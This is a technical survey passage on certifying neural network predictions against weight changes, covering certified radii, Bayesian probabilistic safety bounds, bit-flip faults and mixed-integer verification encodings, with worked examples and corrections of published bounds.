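Weng and colleagues tested the method on fully connected classifiers for four image datasets. They compared the radii with the changes made by a fault sneaking attack, which alters weights to give chosen images the labels the attacker wants while leaving the labels of most other images unchanged. The table gives their results for the last four layers of a ten-layer classifier of handwritten digits. The last column, which is not from their paper, gives the fewest bits that would keep the worst rounding error in a layer below the radius, assuming the layer's largest absolute weight is 1.

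| Altered layer | Certified radius | Largest weight change in the attack | Bits needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (output) | 0.0083 | 0.073 | 7 |
| 9 | 0.0003 | 0.052 | 12 |
| 8 | 0.000026 | 0.048 | 16 |
| 7 | 0.000002 | 0.042 | 19 |

The radius at the output layer is large enough to be useful, because it would cover the changes from 8-bit rounding. Three layers earlier, at layer 7, the radius is about 4,000 times smaller, and the drop is even larger on the other three datasets. Under the same assumption, a sign-bit flip would change a weight by slightly more than 1, which is 120 times the radius at the output layer and half a million times the radius at layer 7.

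The changes needed for the attack to succeed fell much less than the certified radii did, from 0.073 at the output layer to 0.042 at layer 7. Weng and colleagues attribute the shrinking radii to linear bounds that loosen as they pass through more layers. They also take the fall in both measures as a sign that earlier layers are intrinsically more vulnerable. If the attack's changes are close to the smallest that would succeed, the loosening must account for most of the fall in the radii, but a stronger attack might succeed with much smaller changes.

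Certified radii for deep networks can also be small because the networks themselves are fragile. *Escaping Parameter Space* (2026) reports an experiment on ResNet-18, a convolutional network with 18 layers, trained on the small colour photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to the weights reduced its accuracy to 67 per cent. For the images that the noise caused the network to misclassify, the true radius can hardly be above 0.06, since almost no random draw lies further than six standard deviations from zero. Tighter bounds could not certify a larger radius for these images.

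### Using the radius to quantize

Weng and colleagues also used their radii to build a quantization scheme. They choose a quantization step and integer weights that minimise the training loss while keeping each rounded weight within a threshold of its trained value. This problem is hard to solve directly because the step and the integers are multiplied together. They therefore use the alternating direction method of multipliers, which keeps one continuous and one integer copy of the weights, updates them in turn, and penalises the difference between them.

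On an eight-layer classifier of house numbers, the thresholds raised test accuracy by around 10 per cent over the same quantization without them, close to the accuracy of the unquantized network.

"Certified weight quantization" does not certify the quantized network. It sets one threshold per layer, by default the median radius of 100 training images, so about half of those images have a radius smaller than the threshold. The radii also come from the one-layer problem, whereas quantization changes all the layers at once.

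For early layers the threshold may be impossible to meet. On the house-number data, layer 7 of the ten-layer network had a radius of 0.000004. An 8-bit layer in this scheme has 64 steps on each side of zero. Steps small enough to keep every rounding error within that radius would cover only weights up to about 0.0005 on either side of zero, and most trained weights are presumably larger.

The accuracy figures fit a simpler explanation, that keeping the rounded weights near the trained ones helps. In a six-layer network with 6-bit weights, accuracy was 83.4 per cent with the smallest of the 100 radii as the threshold and 83 per cent with the largest. It fell to 82.7, 78.6 and 76.1 per cent at two, five and ten times the largest radius. These figures do not depend on whether the threshold lies inside any particular image's radius.

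### A formula instead of a search

Tsai and colleagues derive a bound that needs no search. If the weights of one layer before the output move by at most ε, the margin of class c over class j falls by at most

ε · ‖a‖₁ · R · ‖w_c − w_j‖₁.

As before, a stands for the activations entering the altered layer, and w_c and w_j are the weights leading into the two scores. R is a product with one factor for each layer between the altered layer and the output. Each factor is the largest sum of absolute weights into any one neuron of that layer. If only the output layer changes, the margin falls by at most 2ε·‖a‖₁. The radius is the margin divided by the coefficient of ε in the bound.

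The formula takes little compute because it ignores which neurons are active on x. For a change in the hidden layer of the small network, ‖a‖₁ = 2, there are no layers in between, and the output weights differ by a total of 13/7 + 1/7 = 2. By the formula, the margin can therefore fall by 4ε, which gives a radius of 1/28. The true radius is fourteen times as large. Most of the gap between the two radii comes from h₁, which stays at 0 under small changes but contributes 13/7 to the total of 2.

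When several layers change, Tsai and colleagues add up the losses, using enlarged activations to account for changes in earlier layers. The following table compares the methods on the small network, with the biases fixed.

| Weights that may move | True radius | Weng and colleagues | Tsai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output layer | 0.071 | 0.071 | 0.071 |
| Hidden layer | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.036 |
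| Both layers | 0.071 | 0.057 | 0.023 |

The factor R makes the radius shrink geometrically with depth. If the largest row sum in each layer is 5, each additional layer between the change and the output divides the radius by 5, even if the network amplifies errors by less than that.

As printed, the bound for changes in all layers can also fail in networks with more than one hidden layer. It enlarges the activations by raising every weight after the first layer by ε. This does not always give the largest possible value, because a larger activation multiplied by a negative weight lowers the next activation. In a network with an input of 1, first-layer weights of 2 and 1, second-layer weights of 1 and −1, and output weights of 1 and 0, changes of up to ε = 0.1 can raise the difference between the two scores from 1 to 1.8, but the formula gives a maximum of 1.784. Replacing the enlarged activations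 with upper bounds from interval arithmetic corrects the formula.

Tsai and colleagues also bound the probability that a random unseen input has a harmful weight change within the ball. The bound is the share of training inputs whose margin does not exceed the worst-case loss by a required amount, plus terms that shrink as the training set grows. One of these terms contains a product of weight norms across the layers. The guarantee holds with high probability over the choice of training data and applies to the population of inputs, so it cannot certify any particular prediction.

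The analysis suggests penalising both the worst-case loss of margin and the weight norms during training. In tests on a four-layer digit classifier, using a gradient-based search for harmful weight changes as the attack, the best combination of penalties roughly doubled the area under the curve of accuracy against attack strength. With 2-bit weights, the penalised network lost a third as much accuracy as the standard one. Both are test results, and a stronger attack could lower the accuracy further.

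### From one input to a region

A bound on the effect of weight changes can extend to many inputs if it depends only on how large the inputs are. *Principal Eigenvalue Regularization for Improved Worst-Class Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2025) restates a lemma of this kind by Neyshabur and colleagues. Let a ReLU network have n layers, and let ‖W‖ be the spectral norm of a weight matrix, which is the most it can stretch any vector. If the change U in each layer satisfies ‖U‖ ≤ ‖W‖/n, then for every input of length at most B the output moves by no more than

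e · B · (product of all ‖W‖) · (sum of all ‖U‖/‖W‖), where e ≈ 2.718.

The product again grows quickly with depth, and ten layers that each have a spectral norm of 2 contribute a factor of 1,024. But the lemma covers changes to all layers at once and holds for a whole region of inputs, so one can combine it with an ordinary proof for fixed weights. If DeepPoly shows that the margin is at least m throughout the region, any weight change that moves the output by less than m/√2 throughout the region is safe there.

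For the small network, such a combination gives a radius smaller than the true one. When both inputs lie between 0.8 and 1.2, DeepPoly proves a margin of at least 0.8/7. The hidden value h₂ is at most 1.2, so moving the output weights by ε lowers the margin by at most 2.4ε. Together, these bounds give a radius of 1/21 for the whole region. The true radius is 1/14, the same as at the single input (1, 1), because the input with the smallest margin also has the smallest h₂ and is therefore the least sensitive to the output weights. The combination bounds the margin and h₂ separately, so it pairs the smallest margin with the largest h₂.

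A verifier can keep the connection if it treats the weights and the inputs as variables in the same calculation. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) introduced auto_LiRPA, a software library that makes this possible. The library represents a network as a graph of operations, with both parameters and inputs as starting nodes. Back-substitution from the output to these nodes gives bounds that are linear in all of them. Each starting node can have its own set of permitted values, so in principle the same run can cover a region X and a perturbation set W.

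To do so, the library has to enclose the product of an uncertain weight w and an uncertain activation h between linear functions. If w is at least w₀ and h is at least h₀, then (w − w₀)(h − h₀) cannot be negative, and therefore

w·h ≥ w₀·h + h₀·w − w₀·h₀.

The error of this bound is (w − w₀)(h − h₀), so it is at most the width of the weight's interval times the width of the activation's. This error is tiny for drift of a thousandth, but it can be as large as the product of the weight and the activation when the weight's interval has to contain a sign-bit flip.

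When several operations use the same parameter, back-substitution adds up its coefficients before choosing its worst-case value, so every use of the parameter gets the same value in that last step.

Xu and colleagues used the method to bound the training loss over all weight changes of Euclidean length at most ε, rather than to compute radii for predictions. They trained networks to keep that bound low, to test the idea that networks generalise better when the loss is flat around the trained weights. A bound on the loss can still certify a prediction. If the cross-entropy loss on one image stays below ln 2, or about 0.69, the network gives the correct class a probability above one half, so it predicts that class. A low average loss over many images does not certify the prediction for any one of them.

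Xu and colleagues tested networks with layers of 64, 64 and 10 neurons, trained on 10 or 1 per cent of two standard sets of small greyscale images. Training for flatness tended to improve test accuracy, especially with very large batches, though they could not rule out other effects of the new objective. The example command for clothing images in auto_LiRPA's *Reproducing Our NeurIPS 2020 Paper* sets ε to 0.05. A network of this shape has about 55,000 weights, so if they all change by the same amount, a Euclidean limit of 0.05 allows each to move by only about 0.0002.

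### The smallest change that does harm

A certified radius is a lower bound on the smallest harmful change. Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, derive an exact formula for a related quantity, the smallest change to one layer that makes the network produce a chosen output. They first work backwards from that output to find the change d that it requires in the layer's sums. For a single input with activations a entering the layer, the smallest suitable change to the weights then has Euclidean length

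‖d‖₂ / ‖a‖₂.

In the small network, a change to the output layer can produce a tie by lowering the score of class 1 by 1/14 and raising that of class 2 by 1/14. The activations entering that layer are (0, 1), a vector of length 1, so the smallest change that produces a tie has length √2/14, or about 0.101. It moves two weights by 1/14 each, and the resulting network is the same one that limits the radius of the box.

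Working backwards requires the later layers to be invertible near the current values. An inactive ReLU is not invertible, because many different sums all give an output of 0. The theorem therefore does not apply directly to the hidden layer of the small network, where h₁ is inactive.

The formula gives the smallest change that produces one chosen wrong output, but in an inner layer a smaller change may produce a different wrong output. The formula's value is then an upper bound on the true radius and cannot serve as a certificate. Evans and Tanner checked the formula on a five-layer network with LeakyReLU, a variant of ReLU that is invertible because it gives negative sums a small slope. Their search by training never found a change smaller than the formula's value that altered the predicted class. The smallest changes it found in layers 4 and 5 were close, at 0.110 and 0.112 against the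 formula's 0.104 and 0.105.

In the same network, the required change fell from 0.421 in the first layer to about 0.105 in the last. The early layers were therefore the least sensitive, whereas Weng and colleagues inferred the opposite from their radii. The two results use different norms and very different networks, so neither establishes how sensitivity depends on depth in general. But they show that a small certified radius in an early layer is poor evidence that the layer is fragile.

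For changes in several layers Evans and Tanner have no exact formula. They observe that the smallest harmful change can only get smaller when more layers may move, since leaving the extra layers alone is always an option. Their alternative is a bound based on a Lipschitz constant L, a limit on how far the output can move per unit of change in the parameters. If

margin > √2 · L · (Euclidean length of the change),

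the prediction cannot change. For the output layer of the small network L is 1, and the bound gives 0.101 again, the exact value.

L is hard to obtain for networks with several layers. Weights in different layers multiply each other, so the output can change ever faster as the weights grow, and no finite L holds for all parameter values. A proof needs an L that holds throughout the ball, but Evans and Tanner estimate the steepest rate of change at the trained weights, and the rate may be higher elsewhere in the ball. Their multi-layer thresholds are therefore estimates, although they describe one as provable under the stated assumptions.

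They apply these thresholds to backdoors that compression activates. An attacker can train a network to behave normally at full precision but misclassify images with a certain mark after compression. One of their image classifiers gave marked images the attacker's label 10.1 per cent of the time before compression, and 96.2 per cent of the time after they replaced the final layer's rank-10 weight matrix with a rank-8 approximation. Accuracy on ordinary images hardly changed, so a routine test after compression would probably have missed the backdoor.

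One experiment used a ResNet-18 with a backdoor that pruning activates. For one image, the margin was 2.55 and L was estimated at about 564, so the bound guarantees the prediction for weight changes of length up to 0.0032. Setting the smallest 10 per cent of the weights to zero stayed within this limit. Pruning 16 per cent produced a change of length 0.0726, about 23 times the limit, and the prediction still held, but it failed at 17 per cent. ResNet-18 has roughly 11 million weights, so a change of length 0.0032 that affects them all equally moves each by about a millionth.

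Evans and Tanner also applied both approaches to Phi-2, a language model whose relevant weight matrices have rank 2,560. The Lipschitz bound suggested that compressing these matrices to a rank of about 2,100 would leave the outputs on their samples unchanged. A linear approximation of the exact formula suggested about 1,900, but they describe this approximation as a tool for analysing sensitivity, not a formal certificate.

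## Weight intervals and the probability of safety in Bayesian networks

A certified radius covers every weight vector near the trained one, however unlikely. If the weights vary at random, one can instead ask how probable a harmful change is. Methods for answering this come from work on Bayesian neural networks, which have a probability distribution over their weights instead of fixed values. Training uses the data to update a prior distribution into a posterior, which gives more probability to weights that fit the data. The exact posterior is intractable, so a common approximation, variational inference, gives each weight its own Gaussian distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ.

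Drawing one weight vector θ from the posterior produces an ordinary network, which is either safe on the whole input region X or not. The probability of safety is therefore

P_safe = probability, over the draw of θ, that m(θ, x) > 0 for every x in X.

P_safe still considers the worst case over inputs, but it averages over the weights. A draw of the weights counts as safe only if the network's output is safe for every input in X, and unsafe draws lower P_safe only by their total probability.

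### Adding up safe boxes

Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues introduced a method for computing a lower bound on P_safe in *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020). It draws a weight vector from the posterior and puts a box around it, with sides proportional to the spread of each weight. It then tries to prove that every network in the box is safe on all of X, keeps the box if the proof succeeds, and repeats. If the boxes it keeps do not overlap, their probabilities add up to a lower bound on P_safe. With independent Gaussian weights, the probability of a box with sides from l_j to u_j is the product over all weights of

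Φ((u_j − μ_j)/σ_j) − Φ((l_j − μ_j)/σ_j),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable lies below t.

The proof for a box has to handle uncertain weights and uncertain activations together. The simplest way is interval arithmetic. If a weight lies between w_L and w_U and the activation it multiplies lies between h_L and h_U, the product lies between the smallest and the largest of

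w_L·h_L, w_L·h_U, w_U·h_L, w_U·h_U.

The product of a weight and an input is bilinear, so checking the four corners of their intervals is enough to find its range. Adding the ranges of the products and the bias bounds the neuron's sum, and applying ReLU to both ends bounds its output. A weight whose sign is uncertain causes no difficulty here, unlike in DeepPoly's back-substitution. Wicker and colleagues also give a tighter version that bounds each product by linear functions, as auto_LiRPA does.

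### An example with two Gaussian weights

In the small four-bit network, let the inputs again range between 0.8 and 1.2, so h₁ = 0 and h₂ lies between 0.8 and 1.2. Let the weights w₁ and w₂ from h₂ to the two scores be independent Gaussians with means 0 and −1/7 and standard deviation 0.05, and keep all other parameters fixed. The margin is (w₁ − w₂)·h₂, so a draw is safe exactly when w₁ exceeds w₂, which happens with probability 97.8 per cent.

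Suppose the first box is centred on the means and extends one standard deviation each way. w₁ lies between −0.05 and 0.05, and w₂ between about −0.193 and −0.093. The score of class 1 is at least −0.06 and the score of class 2 at most −0.074 by the corner rule, so the box is safe. Each weight falls inside its interval with probability 0.683, so the box has probability 0.683², or 46.6 per cent.

Suppose the second draw is two standard deviations above the mean in both weights. In its box, w₁ lies between 0.05 and 0.15, and w₂ between −0.093 and 0.007. The class 1 score is at least 0.04 and the class 2 score at most 0.009, so this box is safe too. Its probability is 0.157², or 2.5 per cent, which raises the lower bound to 49.1 per cent. More boxes would bring the bound closer to the true value.

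### The published bounds and their correction

Wicker and colleagues tested the method on a small regression problem and then on a collision-avoidance network for aircraft with one hidden layer of 512 neurons. With 2,000 to 10,500 draws for each of four properties, they reported lower bounds on the probability of safety between 0.970 and 0.9999. The linear version gave slightly higher bounds than the interval version but took about five times as long. They also tested digit classifiers with two hidden layers. With 256 neurons per layer, they reported bounds above 0.9 for more than half of 100 images, and with 512 neurons per layer, an average bound within 5 per cent of a sampling estimate.

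These figures are unreliable because the published code overestimates the bounds, although the method itself is correct. *Tight Verification of Probabilistic Robustness in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Batten, Hosseini and Lomuscio, 2024) identified the error. For each weight separately, the code computes the probability of falling in any of the kept intervals, then multiplies these probabilities across the weights. In the two-weight example this gives (0.683 + 0.157)², or 70.6 per cent, instead of 49.1 per cent. The extra probability comes from combinations that neither box contains, such as w₁ = −0.05 with w₂ = 0.007, where class 2 wins.

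Batten and colleagues reran the digit experiments with corrected code, but not the collision-avoidance ones. They also introduced two methods that choose better boxes. Pure Iterative Expansion (PIE) starts with a small box around each draw and enlarges it until the proof fails. Gradient-guided Iterative Expansion (GIE) does the same, but extends the box further in directions that do not reduce the margin, according to the network's gradient. In the two-weight example, those directions are upwards for w₁ and downwards for w₂. A box centred on the means can contain at most 72 per cent of the probability before it includes an unsafe network, while a box extended in those directions can contain up to 85 per cent.

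The table gives the average lower bound on P_safe for some of the digit classifiers. Each method used the same number of proof attempts per image. The parameter counts are calculated from the layer sizes.

| Hidden layers | Parameters | Pixel change | Fixed boxes, corrected | PIE | GIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 128 | 102,000 | 0.025 | 26.0% | 56.9% | 58.4% |
| 1 × 512 | 407,000 | 0.025 | 10.0% | 35.0% | 37.3% |
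| 2 × 50 | 42,000 | 0.01 | 58.6% | 67.3% | 71.8% |
| 2 × 256 | 269,000 | 0.001 | 72.0% | 74.0% | 74.0% |
| 2 × 512 | 670,000 | 0.001 | 22.0% | 22.0% | 26.1% |
| 2 × 1024 | 1,864,000 | 0.001 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

For a classifier of small colour photographs in which only the last three layers were Bayesian, the bounds were 22.0, 27.1 and 35.6 per cent, even though the images did not change. For most of the networks, a gap remained between the best bound and an estimate from sampling.

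### Why boxes hold so little probability

The probability of a box is a product with one factor per weight, so it can be tiny even when every factor is close to 1. Batten and colleagues consider a network with 1,000 parameters and a box that extends three standard deviations on either side of every mean. Each weight lies in its interval with probability 0.997, but the probability that all of them do is below 0.08. Centering the box on the means gives the highest probability possible for a box of this size. A box of the same size centered on a typical draw of the weights has probability below 10⁻¹³, because many of the drawn weights are some way from their means. Adding boxes does not solve the problem, because the number required grows exponentially with the number of weights.

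The probability inside a box rises abruptly as the box gets larger. For the classifier with 102,000 parameters, a box centred on the means contains less than 10⁻¹¹⁹ of the probability at three standard deviations, 0.16 per cent at four and 94 per cent at five. A useful bound therefore depends on proving that a single box is safe when all the weights can move by about five standard deviations at once. This probably helps explain why the results are nearly all-or-nothing. In the network with one layer of 256 neurons, 89.1 per cent of correctly classified images had a bound either above 99.9 per cent or below 0.1 per cent.

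The proofs succeed on such large networks partly because the posteriors are very narrow. In the networks that Batten and colleagues took from the 2020 paper, the standard deviation is about 0.00001, so five standard deviations are 0.00005. Rounding to 8 bits can move a weight nearly 80 times that distance if the layer's largest weight is 1. The 2 × 50 network, which Batten and colleagues trained themselves, has standard deviations of about 0.001.

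### Upper bounds, averages and tails

Wicker, Patane and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks*, extended the box method to compute upper bounds on P_safe by collecting boxes in which every network is unsafe. They applied it to 40 collision-avoidance networks with 125 hidden neurons each, and divided the possible inputs into 1.8 million regions. They reported P_safe above 0.98 in 74 per cent of the regions and below 0.05 in about 21 per cent.

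Those results don't fit the paper's stated settings of five boxes per region, each extending 2.5 standard deviations either side of a draw. Even if a network had only 1,000 independent Gaussian weights, five such boxes could together hold at most 0.002 per cent of the probability, a total far below 0.98. The cause of the discrepancy is unclear. On a traffic-sign classifier with 98 per cent accuracy, the method certified none of the images tested, a negative result that overestimation can't explain. Certification succeeded only after a form of robust training that reduced accuracy to 72 per cent.

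The 2023 paper also bounds the Bayesian network's final prediction, which averages the class probabilities over the whole posterior. *BNN-DP* (2023), by Adams and colleagues, also bounds the network's predictions, using dynamic programming to split the calculation into a sequence of smaller problems. An average prediction is the wrong quantity to bound for hardware, because each chip with imprecise weights computes with a single weight vector, and the average over all chips can be correct even if many of them fail.

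*Make Sure You're Unsure* (Berrada and colleagues, 2021) avoids boxes by turning verification into an optimisation problem, with a penalty function attached to each layer's constraint. Any choice of functions gives a valid bound, and the best choice gives the exact answer, though finding it may be impractical. According to Wicker and colleagues, the method requires a posterior cut off to a finite range. That restriction would suit a device whose weights have a guaranteed tolerance.

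Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-Averse Certification of Bayesian Neural Networks*, look at the worst outcomes instead of the average. Their tool, RAC-BNN, randomly samples both inputs and weights and estimates the conditional value at risk, which is the average result among the worst share α of outcomes (the worst quarter if α = 0.25). The tool also encloses the outputs in a polytope. By their formula, about 5,840 independent samples are enough to enclose at least 99 per cent of the outputs of a ten-class network in a box, with 99.9 per cent confidence, regardless of how many weights the network has.

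The resulting guarantee is weaker because it can fail with a small probability and covers inputs drawn from a distribution, not every input in X. The bound on the worst outcomes also converges slowly. With ten classes, one term of its error shrinks with the tenth root of the number of samples, so halving that term takes 1,024 times as many samples.

### Why a probability does not protect against an attacker

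A lower bound of 99 per cent on the probability of safety leaves the networks that make up the other 1 per cent without a proof. Some of these may be safe, but an attacker who can choose the weights needs only one that is unsafe. Zhang and colleagues, the developers of BFAVerifier, cite an attack on quantized networks that succeeds by flipping, on average, a single critical bit. Such a bit is rare among all the bits in memory, but this does not matter if the attacker can search for it.

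Bit flips also do not follow the posterior. In the two-weight example, flipping the sign bit of w₂ moves it from −1/7 to 1, a change of almost 23 standard deviations. A change that large has a probability below 10⁻¹¹⁵ under the Gaussian distribution, but a single fault can cause it. The two weights have eight bits in total, and flipping either sign bit changes the prediction, so a quarter of the possible single-bit flips are harmful even though P_safe is 97.8 per cent.

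Even P_safe = 1 would not rule out a successful attack. Bit flips can produce only finitely many networks, and any finite set has probability zero under a continuous distribution, so all of these networks could be unsafe without lowering P_safe.

Each box gives a worst-case guarantee. If a box contains the weights that result from a flip, its proof covers that flip regardless of the posterior. But the method places its boxes where the posterior has most of its probability, and sign flips move the weights far outside that region. BFAVerifier instead builds intervals around the values that flips can produce, for one parameter at a time.

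### What the method offers for random device noise

The weights on analog chips vary at random, so an engineer could replace the posterior with a measured distribution of device errors. P_safe would then be the share of chips that classify every input in X correctly. If a particular chip's measured weights fall inside one of the proved boxes, that chip is certain to be safe on X, even if the assumed distribution is wrong.

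P_safe depends on the distribution of the weights, including how errors in different weights are related. Even if each weight keeps the same Gaussian distribution, P_safe falls from 97.8 to 92.3 per cent when the errors in w₁ and w₂ are always equal and opposite, and rises to 100 per cent when they are always equal. The product formula assumes independence, so it can give a wrong answer when errors are correlated, for example when temperature shifts many weights together.

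Each bound also applies to only one input region and one draw of the weights. If 99 per cent of chips are safe on each of 100 images, every chip may still fail on one of them. Using only boxes proved safe for all 100 images avoids this problem but lowers the bound. If the noise changes with every use, a 99.9 per cent chance of safety per draw leaves only a 37 per cent chance that 1,000 independent draws are all safe.

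For moderate failure rates, sampling is probably more practical than proving boxes of weights safe. An engineer can draw weight vectors from the noise distribution and run DeepPoly on each resulting network. If 2,995 independent draws all pass, then with 95 per cent confidence at least 99.9 per cent of chips are safe on X. The number of draws needed does not depend on the number of weights, but it grows as the failure rate to be ruled out shrinks. Showing with the same confidence that failures are rarer than one in a billion would take about three billion draws. Adding up the probabilities of proved boxes avoids this limit if the verifier can prove a large enough box.

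Modelling random bit flips, such as those caused by radiation, requires a discrete distribution. If exactly one of the small network's 48 bits flips, and all are equally likely to flip, the probability of safety for inputs between 0.8 and 1.2 is 83 per cent, because DeepPoly proved 40 of the flips harmless. This calculation requires a proof for each altered network, but no boxes.

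## Mixed-integer encodings and the product of weight and activation

DeepPoly, certified radii and boxes of weights all depend on relaxations, so they can fail to prove that a safe prediction is safe. Mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) can avoid this failure. An MILP is a list of linear constraints on unknown numbers, some of which must be integers. A solver either finds values that satisfy every constraint or proves that none exist. To verify a network, one writes constraints that describe its computation exactly and adds the condition that the margin is zero or negative. Any solution is then a counterexample, and if there is no solution, the property holds.

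Encoding a network as a mixed-integer linear program (MILP) is routine when the weights are fixed. Uncertain weights make it harder because the product of a weight and an activation is not linear when both are unknown. Whether an MILP can still encode that product exactly depends on whether the weight can take finitely many values or any value in an interval, and on how many connections use the weight.

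### The encoding for fixed weights

A neuron's weighted sum is already linear when the weights are numbers, so only the ReLU needs an integer variable. Suppose that the sum z lies between l and u, with l < 0 < u, and that the output is h = max(0, z). Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, introduce a variable a that must be 0 or 1, and four constraints:

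h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·a, h ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

If a = 1, the last constraint becomes h ≤ z, so h equals z and z cannot be negative. If a = 0, the third constraint becomes h ≤ 0, so h is 0 and z cannot be positive. Every solution therefore has h = max(0, z). A neuron whose sum cannot change sign needs no binary variable.

*An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks* (Lomuscio and Maganti, 2017) uses an equivalent encoding with one large constant M in place of u and −l. It shows that the program has a solution exactly when some permitted input leads to an output in the specified set.

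If a can take any value between 0 and 1, the last two constraints together allow h to be as large as u·(z − l)/(u − l), which is DeepPoly's upper bound. Requiring a to be 0 or 1 removes this slack. For the altered four-bit network, in which the weight from x₂ to h₁ is 0.5, and inputs between 0.8 and 1.2, relaxing a gives DeepPoly's lower bound of about 0.071 on the margin, while keeping a binary gives the true minimum of 0.08.

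Solvers apply branch and bound to the relaxed program, so tight values of l and u save a lot of work. Tjeng and colleagues first compute these values by interval arithmetic, then refine them with linear programs only for neurons whose sign is still undecided. On a convolutional digit classifier, this reduced the average time per image from 7.8 to 3.5 seconds. Computing the bounds for only the permitted neighbourhood of each image saved more time. When the bounds were computed for all possible images instead, the average was 58 seconds, not counting an hour of initial work.

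With these improvements, Tjeng and colleagues verified networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs, a large share of which could not change sign on the inputs considered. For one digit classifier, they found a harmful change of at most 0.1 per pixel for 4.38 per cent of the test images and proved that none existed for the rest.

Even with an exact encoding, the solver can make rounding errors. Lomuscio and Maganti warn that these errors can make a reachable output look unreachable, which would make the verifier unsound. They therefore allow small violations of the constraints between layers, minimise the total violation, and accept a solution if the total is within a limit of 10⁻⁶, or 10⁻⁴ for problems with binary inputs.

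Large constants make the rounding problem worse. If a solver treats a = 10⁻⁶ as zero and u is a million, the constraint h ≤ u·a still allows h to be 1 when it should be 0. A flipped exponent bit in a 32-bit floating-point weight can require bounds so large that the constraint has no effect. These encodings therefore suit low-bit integer weights far better than floating-point weights.

The encoding has changed little since 2017. In *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Liu and colleagues (2026) use essentially the same constraints, with fixed weight matrices, to study how a solver can reuse work from an earlier problem. Their results are relevant to the naive method of verifying every altered network separately. If only the size of the input region changes, the weights that multiply the unknowns stay the same. The lower bounds from the earlier run are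 simple functions of the numbers that did change, so the solver can update them with little computation. If the network's weights change, most of the constraints change too, and although the solver can keep the structure of its search, its earlier bounds may no longer be valid. Bosman and colleagues still measured savings from reusing work between different networks, but they used an open-source solver that nobody has compared with the best ones on this task.

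### A weight with finitely many values

A bit flip leaves a weight with finitely many possible values, and binary variables can select among them. Let the stored bits v_Q, …, v_1 be unknowns that must be 0 or 1. The product of the weight and an activation x is then

Δ · (−2^(Q−1)·v_Q·x + 2^(Q−2)·v_(Q−1)·x + … + v_1·x).

Each term contains the product of one binary variable δ and one real number x. If x lies between 0 and M, a new variable p can replace this product, subject to four linear constraints:

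p ≤ M·δ, p ≤ x, p ≥ x − M·(1 − δ), p ≥ 0

When δ = 1, the second and third constraints force p = x, and when δ = 0, the first and fourth force p = 0, so the replacement is exact. It works in every layer if M is a valid bound on x in all the altered networks, not just the trained one.

Consider the weight from h₂ to y₂ in the small network, stored as 1111. The constraint

(1 − v₄) + (1 − v₃) + (1 − v₂) + (1 − v₁) ≤ 1

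allows at most one of its bits to flip. With p₁ to p₄ standing for the products of the bits and h₂, the score of class 2 is

y₂ = (6/7)·h₁ + (−8·p₄ + 4·p₃ + 2·p₂ + p₁)/7.

For inputs between 0.8 and 1.2, h₁ and the score of class 1 are both 0. The smallest margin is −1.2, at v₄ = 0 with both inputs at 1.2. One run of the solver therefore finds both the harmful bit and the input that gives the smallest margin.

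The program handles shared parameters by using the same bit variables for every connection that shares a parameter, so all the copies change together. Linear constraints can also limit how many parameters an attacker alters. For the digit classifier with about 109,700 eight-bit parameters, a single program could cover all 3.9 × 10¹¹ ways of flipping one bit in each of two parameters.

Such a program may still be impossible to solve in practice. It would have 877,600 binary variables for the bits alone, and the relaxed constraints are weak. If δ = 1/2 and x = M/2, they allow any p from 0 to M/2, and the program multiplies this range by 128 steps for the sign bit of an eight-bit weight. The solver may have to split on many bits before its bounds become useful. In BFAVerifier, Zhang and colleagues use an MILP only when a faster analysis fails.

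### Interval weights that act once

On an analog chip, a weight can have any value in an interval from l to u, so there are no bits to select. A different observation helps if the activation x is not negative. The product w·x then lies between l·x and u·x, and it can take every value in between. Given a number p in that range, the weight w = p/x produces it if x is positive, and if x is 0, so is p. The program can therefore drop the weight and keep only

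l·x ≤ p ≤ u·x,

which is linear because l and u are constants.

Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal (2020), in *Abstraction based Output Range Analysis for Neural Networks*, use this idea to encode interval neural networks. For each neuron, let L be the sum of the incoming activations multiplied by their lowest weights, plus the lowest bias, and let U be the corresponding sum with the highest values. Their constraints on the output h are

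L ≤ h, 0 ≤ h, h ≤ U + M·q, h ≤ M·(1 − q),

where q is 0 or 1. If q = 0, the output lies between L and U. If q = 1, it is 0, which the first constraint permits only when L is not positive, so that some choice of weights gives a sum of 0 or less.

Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal claim that this encoding is exact without restricting the signs of the activations, but their proof works only for non-negative activations. When x is negative, the lowest weight gives the largest product, so L becomes the upper bound and U the lower. Suppose a single connection has a weight between −1 and 1, a bias of 0 and an input of −1. The true output can be anything from 0 to 1. But L is 1 and U is −1, so q = 0 requires 1 ≤ h ≤ −1, while q = 1 requires h to be both 0 and at least 1. The program therefore has no solution, and a verifier would report any property as proved. Activations after a ReLU are never negative,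 so the error can arise only at the network's inputs. It can occur with signed measurements such as angles or speeds, but not with pixel values between 0 and 1.

One more binary variable for each signed input repairs the encoding. Write x as x⁺ − x⁻, where both parts are non-negative and the binary variable forces one of them to be 0. The product then ranges exactly over

l·x⁺ − u·x⁻ ≤ p ≤ u·x⁺ − l·x⁻.

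If x is positive, this is the earlier rule. If x is negative, the bounds become u·x and l·x, in the correct order.

Unlike plain interval arithmetic, the encoding preserves the fact that several products depend on the same activation. Let all eight weights of the small network drift by up to ε, with both inputs between 0.8 and 1.2. For ε below 0.46, h₁ is 0 and h₂ is positive throughout this region. The score of class 1 is at least −ε·h₂ and that of class 2 is at most (−1/7 + ε)·h₂, so

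margin ≥ (1/7 − 2ε)·h₂.

This is positive for every ε below the true radius, 1/14. For the single input (1, 1), the interval method of Weng and colleagues certified only about 0.057.

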